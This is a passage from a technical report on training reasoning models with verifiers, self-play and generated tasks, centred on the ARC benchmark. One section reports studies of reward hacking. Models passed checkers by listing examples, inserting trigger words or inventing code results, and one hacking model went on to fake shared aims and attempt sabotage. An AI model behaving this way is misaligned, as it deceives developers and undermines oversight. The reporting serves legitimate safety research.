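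The same arithmetic applies to lucky guesses if $p$ is the share of attempts with sound reasoning and $f$ is the chance that an unsound attempt still gives the right answer. If the output is a single cell and the solver guesses among ten colours, $f$ is 0.1, and at $p = 0.1$ nearly half of the accepted traces are guesses. For a large grid with varied contents, $f$ is close to zero. This low $f$ helps a loop that runs on ARC tasks, because the tasks that a model rarely solves are the ones that could extend its coverage most.

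### Training with a faulty verifier

The formula gives the share of bad traces but not their effect on the model. Most experiments on that effect use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. False rejects do more damage here than in a loop that trains only on accepted traces, because they push the model away from a right answer rather than just wasting an attempt.

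#### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed verifiers that make mistakes at random. In their theory, the outcome depends on

$$J = \text{share of right answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}$$

A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. As long as $J$ is positive, errors slow the training down but do not change where it ends. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and found the turning point at zero, as the theory predicted. Real training is finite, though, so slower learning can still mean a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi report that at $J = 0.3$ the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared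 with 20.8 for clean rewards.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 MBPP problems and reversed every test result for some groups of attempts at a problem. With 20% of the groups reversed, the average score on 90 other problems stayed within one point of the 89.0 out of 100 achieved without reversals. The loss was two points at 30% and substantial at 40%.

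If a fifth of the groups push the model in exactly the wrong direction and the rest push it in the right one, the average push is still in the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength. Errors in checking single attempts did more harm because they mixed up right and wrong answers within a group. The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, since the confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss of 2.9 points.

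Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with model judges. The best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0 for clean training. They ran each judge once.

#### Wrong reference answers

Random errors cancel out over many attempts, but an error in the answer key leads to the same wrong verdict every time. Earlier research had suggested that even consistent errors hardly mattered, because a model trained only on wrong answers to math problems came within 5% of one trained on correct answers.

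In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined the data behind that result and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had marked an equivalent form of the correct answer as wrong. After they removed these, training on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers left the model 8% to 10% less accurate than training on correct ones. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

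Human errors had a similar effect. In a sample of 600 database-query tasks, 372 had faulty reference answers. Models trained on the original sample were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

Random reference answers did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training. The other wrong answers in the mathematical data came from the same model that was being trained, and Zhu and Kang suggest that training on them reinforced mistakes it already tended to make. As *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out, training can reinforce a wrong reference answer only if the model sometimes produces that answer itself. The verifier-based loop would run the same risk if a model wrote the answer keys for its own tasks, but it largely avoids this when a program computes the answers, as in the ARC generators.

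#### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added specific faults to a perfect verifier and trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers. With correct rewards, the models improved from about 20% to 90%. Random errors and false rejects mostly delayed this progress. Even a verifier that rejected every English answer only slowed training, because one model learned to answer in Chinese.

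False accepts did more harm. When the verifier also accepted answers that were close to correct, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and progress stalled. In another test, the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word. With "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary, because the model put the word at the start and otherwise reasoned much as before. With "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write what looked like code and make up the result.

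The verifier's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides. It led to worse results because it steadily pushed the model's answers in one direction. Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the stalling, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

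These faults were artificial, and faults in real test suites can be less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems with the original tests, about three per problem, and a second copy with about a hundred different tests per problem. The original tests raised the measured reward by 8.37 points, but the two copies differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite, and judged about half of them to be wrong.

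The share of such programs did not grow during training, and the model was already making these mistakes beforehand. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. However, all the main runs lasted only 400 steps, so the results don't rule out that a larger model would find and exploit the gaps.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs, and that the worst errors are false accepts that a model can learn to produce at will. They also warn that the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 even with random rewards, but models from other families improved little or got worse. Almost any reward can look useful on an old benchmark that the model has already seen. The Qwen model had probably seen MATH-500, since it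 could reproduce the rest of more than half the problems when given the first 60% of each.

### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking is when a model learns to earn the reward without doing what the task intends. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied it in puzzles that resemble ARC. The model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to state a rule that separates them, such as "eastbound trains have a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule labeled the trains in the puzzle correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one.

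To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and tested the same answer again, since a real rule would still work but a list of names would not. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3, which had trained with verifiers, sometimes gave lists. Older models without such training, such as GPT-4o, never did. GPT-5-mini gave no lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Most lists appeared on the harder puzzles.

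A training experiment suggests that the checker was the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker. The copy trained with the original checker increasingly gave answers that failed the renaming test, while the copy whose checker included that test did not. Standard ARC scoring blocks this shortcut because listing the demonstrations doesn't give the answer for a new test grid.

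Reward hacking can also pass from one model's traces to another model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first trained on traces, 1.2% of which contained hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to hack within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Filtering the traces with an accurate verifier prevented this. A few bad traces can therefore matter if they all teach the same trick. Miscellaneous flaws, like the 16 in Nguyen and Trinh's traces, are less likely to do that.

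Some evidence suggests that the effects of a faulty checker extend beyond the training tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about reward hacking and then trained it on programming tasks from the company's training programme. The model learned to hack, and it also began to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts improved its behaviour in conversations, but the problems persisted in agentic tasks.

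Three measures worked: preventing the reward hacking, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting. With the third measure, the model still hacked, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that much of the harm arose because the model had associated reward hacking with forbidden behaviour.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) had earlier found a weaker effect. It examined a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had learned to hack rewards and a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of hacking. Both showed some misaligned behaviour but scored 0% on the main test for it. Deliberate hacking may also differ from the ordinary errors of a weak verifier. The wrongly rewarded programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts, and Zhang did not test whether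 rewarding such mistakes affects behaviour more widely.

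## Training on accepted traces and repeating the loop

Once a developer has a source of tasks and a verifier, the loop itself is short:

```
for each round:
    generate tasks and drop the faulty ones
    for each task:
        have the model write 8 traces
        score each trace: 1 if the verifier accepts its answer, else 0
    update the model, either by
        (a) imitating the traces that scored 1, or
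        (b) making traces that beat their task's average more likely
            and traces that fell below it less likely
```

Researchers call option (a) rejection sampling and option (b) reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Imitating accepted traces

In rejection sampling, the developer discards the rejected traces and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the others word by word, as if a person had written them. Zelikman and colleagues introduced a well-known version, STaR, in 2022. They had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, then trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. A year later, ReST alternated between generating a batch of outputs and training on those that scored above a threshold.

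According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), methods like STaR stop improving once they have used up what the starting model can produce. This makes sense for a fixed set of questions, because a question the model always gets wrong contributes no traces, and one it always gets right contributes only reasoning the model can already write. Generating new tasks is a way to keep supplying traces the model can learn from.

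### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. In the common method GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ from the verifier. As *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training then depends on how each reward compares with the rest of its group:

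$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This quantity is called the advantage. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the two successful traces more likely and the six failed ones somewhat less likely.

If all eight attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight fail. Either way the developer has paid for eight attempts and the model learns nothing from them. For a task with solve rate $p$, the chance of a useful, mixed group is

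$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Solve rate | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.8% |

A thousand tasks with a solve rate of 0.5 therefore yield about 992 useful groups, while a thousand with a solve rate of 0.01 yield about 77 at the same cost. Larger groups help, but even 64 attempts at a task with a solve rate of 0.01 have only a 47% chance of including a success.

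This is why task generators aim for tasks that the model solves sometimes. The right difficulty changes during training, because a task that the model solves half the time today may be trivial after a few rounds. A developer can make a large pool of tasks and discard those with unsuitable solve rates, but measuring the solve rates also takes attempts. The alternative is to train the generator to produce tasks of the right difficulty.

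### Models that set their own tasks

In self-play, one model proposes tasks and another solves them, or a single model takes both roles. The proposer earns a reward for tasks of useful difficulty, and both roles improve through reinforcement learning.

#### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to both propose and solve tasks about short Python programs. Suppose a program doubles every even number in a list, so that the input [1, 2, 4] gives [1, 4, 8]. The model can practise by predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that would give the output, or writing the program from several input-output pairs. In the third type of task, which resembles an ARC task, the solver sees half of the pairs and a short description, and its program has to work on the other half too.

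A Python interpreter runs each proposed program twice and accepts it only if it finishes without an error and gives the same output both times. The interpreter also supplies the correct answers. Zhao and colleagues started the model with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, they showed the model a sample of its own earlier tasks and instructed it to write something different.

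The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

The version built on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, although the models it was compared with had trained on thousands of problems chosen by people. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps while the larger ones were still improving.

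These averages need some caution because most of the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement was in mathematics, and other Qwen models have improved on mathematics benchmarks even with random rewards. Llama 3.1 8B, from a different model family, gained only 3.2 points from Absolute Zero and 4.5 from ordinary training on mathematics problems.

#### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied self-play to mathematics questions in plain language, without a program to check the answers. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver. The Solver answers each question ten times, and a majority vote supplies the reference answer. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

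$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree, and at 10% or 90% agreement it falls to 0.2. In each round the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those for which three to seven of its ten answers agreed.

After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base had gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.6 at the start, 52.1 after training on questions from an untrained Challenger, and 53.7 with the full method, so about two thirds of its improvement did not depend on training the Challenger.

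Further rounds made the models worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three and then dropped sharply. Less accurate reference answers may be part of the cause. In a sample that GPT-4o checked, 79% were right in the first round and 63% in the third. But Huang and colleagues found no single level of accuracy at which the models began to decline. The smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its reference answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. They suspect that training a model only on data it generated also narrows its range and amplifies its biases.

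#### Faulty tasks and faulty rewards

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated two parts of self-play that can go wrong, the selection of training tasks and the solver's reward. As in Absolute Zero, a model proposed Python programs and predicted their output. A filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The solver was rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreement among its own answers.

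With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to 71% when the rewards came from the true output, and to 67% when they came from agreement. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under both kinds of reward. The proposer had begun to write programs whose output depended on chance or on display details, so there was often no stable answer to learn. When the reward came from agreement, the solver also learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward.

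Accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of the invalid programs, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%. According to the theory of Rad and colleagues, random verifier errors at that rate should only slow training on a fixed set of tasks. In self-play, however, invalid tasks also change what the proposer writes next, so the errors compound.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny arithmetic language in which every program has exactly one output. Without the filter, a solver with true rewards neither collapsed nor improved. ARC generators have a similar advantage if their rules are deterministic programs.

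Even with a perfect filter, the model improved quickly for only 160 steps, then more slowly for about 280 more as it reused old tasks, and then hardly at all. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were still suitable for training.

#### Longer runs in 2026

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) made the best-documented attempt to keep self-play going. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model, the Solver, 3,323 mathematical statements to prove in Lean and trained it for 200 rounds, with eight attempts at each statement per round. For every statement still unproved, a second copy of the model, the Conjecturer, wrote a simpler related statement as a stepping stone. A third copy, the Guide, scored these new statements for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward was the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score, which was zero if the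 Solver never proved the new statement or if it was among the easiest for the Solver.

The method proved more statements than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original set, and a curve fitted to the results puts its ceiling 7% higher. It also beat the score of a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family, which had four attempts per statement. The fitted ceiling is 67% of the statements, so about a third would stay unproved however long the run lasted. All of these figures count statements in the training set that a model proved at least once, so they show how much of a fixed list of hard problems can be solved through training. They don't measure performance on unseen problems.

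*J-Zero* (2026) addresses the unreliable judge by training a judge alongside the other two roles. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the model made it. For example, an answer the Solver built from smaller parts should be better than one it wrote all at once. J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods it was compared with got worse after two. It outperformed them by an average of 4.2 points in domains with checkable answers and 8.0 points in others.

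*CompassPlay* (2026) questions whether difficulty is the right target, since two equally hard tasks can teach different things. It keeps a small set of reference tasks that represent the desired skills, and rewards a proposed task if training on it would push the model's weights in a similar direction to training on the reference tasks. Using this reward instead of Absolute Zero's added 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. In theorem proving, it matched the results of 150 rounds of a difficulty-based method with 40% less GPU time. A developer who wants to do well on a particular benchmark could naturally use its public tasks as the reference set.

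### Learning from failed ARC programs

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) applies a loop of this kind to ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues report that its system, SOAR, won second prize for papers in the 2025 competition. For each task, a language model writes 3,000 Python programs, then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the promising ones, using their errors on the demonstrations. SOAR chooses the answer by a vote among the programs' outputs, giving more weight to programs that did better on the demonstrations. It then trains the model on the results of this search.

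SOAR finds no correct program for most tasks at first, so it also uses the incorrect programs. In the earlier task with the vertical lines, a program that fills the whole column is wrong. But if the program's outputs replace the task's original outputs, it correctly solves a different task, "fill the column of each coloured cell". This relabelling creates a new task with a correct answer, without a verifier.

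Pourcel and colleagues compared several ways of choosing up to 50 programs per task for training. The figures show how many of the public training tasks a 14-billion-parameter model then solved with 3,000 samples.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| Correct programs only | 34.7% |
| Random programs, relabelled | 32.4% |
| The best programs, relabelled | 34.3% |
| 25 of the best and 25 of the worst, relabelled | 36.5% |

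Relabelling added less than two points over training on correct programs alone, and it did worse when the programs were chosen at random. Many failed programs probably carry out rules that no person would put in a puzzle.

SOAR ran for four rounds on the training tasks and then for two more on the 400 public evaluation tasks, without using their answers. The next table shows the share of evaluation tasks solved at each stage. "Own traces" come from one earlier round of the same model, and "pooled traces" come from all rounds of all five models.

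| Model | Search only | Own traces | Pooled traces | Two more rounds on the evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 14.3% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 19.9% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 25.3% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.6% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 26.3% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.5% |

A vote across all five models reached 52%. For four of the five, the largest gain came from training on the pooled traces. The extra rounds of data account for some of that gain, but the smaller models also learned from programs that larger ones had written. A model that trains only on its own traces seems to gain much less.

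SOAR's gains shrank with each round. Training made the search more productive, but the final scores still required a search over 6,000 programs per task.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model can train only on answers that it sometimes gets right. It is therefore possible that the loop adds no abilities and merely makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. An invented example with two tasks shows how pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions:

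| | Solve rate, task A | Solve rate, task B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.02 | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 0.9 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

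Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. In a separate test, the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them, but the test covered only two competition problems, a small basis for a general conclusion.

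Training on traces from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts. So training a small model on a large model's solutions can extend what the small model is able to do, even if a loop on its own traces could not.

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had trained for too few steps and on tasks that were too uniform. One of the coding models had trained for 832 steps. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a run of more than 3,000 steps across five domains, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving on both pass@1 and pass@k. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result.

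*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers another reply, arguing that a model can learn to solve a complex problem by becoming reliable at its parts. Suppose a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 400 attempts, so a group of eight attempts nearly always contains no correct one to train on. If practice on simpler tasks raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time.

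This suggests that the choice of tasks matters more than the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the problems that most require new reasoning give no reward to learn from. It argues that an ordered sequence of tasks can overcome this limit.

The Lean experiment by Bailey and colleagues provides some of the best evidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning never proved 1,346 of the statements. With generated stepping stones, the same starting model proved almost 10% of these. This comparison somewhat favors self-play, because its run was twice as long and the list includes only statements that ordinary reinforcement learning failed to prove. But self-play also proved more statements than repeated sampling from the unchanged model, a comparison in which the models studied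 by Yue and colleagues fell short.

Training on a fixed set of problems appears mostly to make a model's existing abilities more reliable, while training on well-chosen intermediate tasks can extend what the model is able to do. An ARC score does not distinguish between these effects. With two independent attempts at a task, raising the solve rate per attempt from 0.02 to 0.6 raises the chance of solving it from 4% to 84%, whether or not the improvement counts as a new ability.

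### Loss of variety

Repeated training tends to make a model's output less varied. In SOAR, the programs for solved tasks became more alike with every round. For unsolved tasks, variety dropped after the first round and then held steady, possibly because relabelling kept adding unusual programs. Pourcel and colleagues still consider low variety a likely reason why the gains slowed.

Uniform answers also deprive the proposer of a reward signal. Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, a group-based method related to GRPO, and their Solver soon gave nearly the same answer every time. Its solve rates moved towards 0 and 1, where the Conjecturer receives no reward, and self-play then did no better than CISPO alone. They avoided this by training only on correct proofs of statements that the Solver proved at most half the time, which is in effect rejection sampling restricted to hard tasks.

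Proposers can become repetitive too, or learn to write tasks that are hard but useless for training. In R-Zero, removing the penalty for similar questions lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, over 80% of the Conjecturer's statements eventually had the form "A or B or C", and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The Solver could prove many of these statements, but doing so did not help it solve the original problems. Removing the Guide lowered the fitted ceiling modestly, from 67.1% to 65.5%.

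Showing the Conjecturer an unsolved problem to work towards mattered more. With neither the unsolved problem nor the Guide, self-play was no better than reinforcement learning on the original set. Leaving the Conjecturer untrained did help, but the Solver soon mastered everything the Conjecturer could produce.

Other systems bring in outside material or keep a record of past rounds. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), SPICE bases its questions on documents, and R-Few uses a few labelled examples to guide the generator. The paper's own system, DiagEvo, records the causes of recurring mistakes and writes new questions about them. Relaxing the quality filter to let in more tasks lowered accuracy when Pu and colleagues tried it. After 150 steps of stable training, they began admitting 5% of invalid programs, and 300 steps later accuracy was 42%, compared with 67% with the strict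 filter.

Most of these remedies rely on some human judgement about what makes a good task. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after a long trial run, in which they read the generated statements and noted their faults. The Guide did not learn during the main experiment, and they expect the hardest problems to require a Guide that does.

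## What dense coverage means and when it can replace adaptation

A loop that runs for many rounds can produce a huge number of tasks, but the ARC Prize Foundation's argument also requires that those tasks cover the task space densely. *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as "a dense sampling of the task space" and does not define density.

One way to make the idea precise is to write coverage as a probability. Let $P$ be the distribution from which the benchmark's tasks come, $S$ the set of training tasks, and $d$ a measure of how different two tasks are. Suppose the trained model can solve any task within a distance $r$ of a training task without adapting. This distance is the model's reach. Coverage is then

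$$C = \Pr_{t \sim P}\left[\min_{s \in S} d(t, s) \le r\right]$$

A developer can raise $C$ by adding tasks with new rules, by making the generated tasks more like the benchmark's, or by training a model that generalises further. Adding tasks that the model can already generalise to does not raise $C$.

For ARC, the distance would have to compare rules, not grids, because tasks that follow the same rule can look unrelated, and even almost identical grids can follow opposite rules. There is no agreed distance of this kind, so $C$ helps in reasoning about the claim but can't yet be measured on the real benchmark.

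In a much simpler setting, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) calculates coverage exactly. Each input has three symbols. A hidden table turns the first two into an intermediate symbol, and a second table combines that with the third to give the answer. If the pairs AB and CD give the same answer when followed by E, a learner can guess that the pairs are interchangeable. If it has also seen ABF, it can then swap AB for CD to work out the answer for CDF. An unseen input is covered if a series of such swaps turns it into a training input.

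Chang and colleagues trained a small language model on 10,000 examples with 50 symbols. On inputs outside the training data's coverage, its accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, however long they trained it. On inputs within the coverage, accuracy depended on how often the training data had shown two pairs to be interchangeable. Accuracy improved slowly on inputs with only one such piece of evidence, even after extensive training. A training set can therefore cover every part of a task space and still provide too little evidence about some of them.

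### Counting combinations

If every rule is a chain of elementary operations, such as "rotate" or "recolour", and there are 100 operations to choose from, each added step multiplies the number of possible chains by 100.

| Steps in the rule | Possible chains | Largest share that a million tasks can include |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 1% |

A million tasks can include every three-step chain only if the generator never repeats one. If it picks chains at random, a million tasks include about 63% of them, and reaching 99% takes 4.6 million.

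These counts are rough. Many chains have the same effect, as Nguyen and Trinh found, but ARC rules can contain conditions and symbols with their own meanings, which add possibilities. Still, with hundredfold growth, a developer can't list every long combination. A million tasks might be enough for the single transformations common in ARC-AGI-1, but not for the interacting rules of ARC-AGI-2, unless the model learns to combine operations on its own.

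If it does, the number of tasks it needs can be surprisingly small. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, proved this for an ideal learner that has unlimited examples of each training task and sees the result of every step. Such a learner only needs to meet each operation once in each position. With $D$ operations and $T$ steps, there are $DT$ cases to meet. A random task misses any one of them with probability $1 - 1/D$, so the chance that $n$ tasks leave at least one case unmet is at most

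$$DT\left(1 - \frac{1}{D}\right)^n \approx DT\,e^{-n/D}$$

Setting this to 1% gives $n = D\ln(100DT)$. For 100 operations and four steps, that is about 1,060 tasks instead of 100 million.

Real models can come close to this. In one experiment, the answer was whether an odd number of seven chosen digits, out of 15 binary digits, were ones, and each hidden rule used a different set of seven. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained a model on about 122 of the 6,435 possible rules, with the running result written out after each digit, and it was over 95% accurate on the others. In a smaller version of the problem, models that had to give the answer directly did barely better than chance on new rules, however many they had trained on. Traces in the verifier-based loop could help in the same way, because they also contain intermediate steps.

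The choice of training tasks matters as well. In a version with ten digits and three picks, Abedsoltan and colleagues left out every rule whose second pick was digit 5. The model's accuracy on those rules was 45.6%, no better than guessing. When they instead left out every rule that picked both digit 4 and digit 6, accuracy on the missing rules was 96.2%. The model could combine two familiar picks that it had never seen together, but could not use a familiar pick in a new position. A generator whose steps always run in the same order, like Nguyen and Trinh's, could leave such gaps however many tasks it makes.

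### Combinations that are really new

A test can overstate how well a model generalizes if its "new" combinations do the same thing as combinations in the training set. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small models on chains of text operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, and tested them on other chains. Models that gave only the final answer scored about 80% when every test chain had an equivalent in the training set, and nearly zero when none did.

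Even training chains that were only partly equivalent to the test chains helped. Accuracy on the supposedly new chains was 84% when Pruthi and colleagues separated only chains that agreed on more than 95% of inputs, but 4% when they separated all chains that agreed on more than 1%. Models that also learned the intermediate results could handle new chains, but mainly those about as long as the training chains.

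Experiments with reinforcement learning suggest that models need training on combinations of skills as well as on the individual skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, and another on sequences of them. The copy trained on single operations often improved at those but hardly at all at mixed sequences. The copy trained on sequences improved at sequences and did about as well as the other on single operations.

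He and colleagues explain this with a coverage factor. For each situation, they divide how often it arises over a whole sequence by how often it arises in training, and the factor is the largest of these ratios. The chance of failing a sequence is at most this factor times the error rate on single operations. If training matches a ten-step sequence perfectly, the factor is 10, so with a 1% error rate at most 10% of sequences fail. If one situation is five times rarer in training than in the sequence, the factor is 50 and the limit rises to 50%. Training on isolated operations tends to leave out the situations that arise halfway through a sequence.

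The training method also affected how well models handled sequences longer than those in training. Models trained to imitate worked solutions did well at the training lengths but much worse on longer sequences, while the performance of models trained with reinforcement learning dropped less.

*Composition-RL* (2026) found that training on pairs of linked problems also helps a model solve chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs scored 69.4% on these chains, compared with 40.3% when trained on separate problems. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five parts only if its earlier training had included some two-part chains. Without them, the model did not improve, even though it had the separate skills. This conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach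 a model to combine skills it already had. It is therefore unclear how many combined examples a model needs.

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment most like ARC. In its tasks, an object's shape, its colour and the presence of a particular neighbour each trigger a transformation. For example, L-shaped objects might move down and green objects might flip. The solver sees 12 examples in which one or two triggers apply and must predict what happens when all three do. The researchers trained a tiny model with 5.7 million parameters on about 83,000 generated tasks and tested it on combinations of transformations that were not in its training set.

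The model did about as well as the winning system of ARC Prize 2024, which was 1,400 times larger and used test-time training. This is good evidence that training beforehand can replace weight updates during a test. However, the task space was very small, with 10×10 grids and five kinds of transformation, all of which the model had trained on.

### Estimating what a generator has missed

A developer can estimate how much of a generator's output is still unseen, using a method that goes back to the work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Imagine taking one task out of the sample and asking whether any remaining task has the same rule. The answer is no only if the rule occurred once. The share of such tasks therefore estimates the probability that the next task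 will have a new rule:

$$\text{unseen probability} \approx \frac{\text{rules seen exactly once}}{\text{tasks sampled}}$$

If 50,000 rules each occur exactly once in a million tasks, an estimated 5% of further tasks would have a rule that the first million lacked.

The estimate is accurate for a sample of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about $0.6/n$, which for a million tasks means a typical error of less than 0.1 percentage points. This result assumes independent draws, so it doesn't apply directly to a generator that avoids its earlier tasks. The estimate also requires the developer to recognise when two programs carry out the same rule.

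The bigger limitation is that the 5% describes the generator's distribution, not the benchmark's. A million tasks from Hodel's RE-ARC generators would contain each of the 400 rules about 2,500 times. No rule would occur just once, so the estimated probability of an unseen rule would be zero. That estimate is correct for RE-ARC but does not apply to hidden ARC tasks with other rules.

The share of tasks a model would fail can also differ from the unseen probability. The model might generalise well enough to solve a task with an unseen rule, or it might fail a task with a rule it has met only once.

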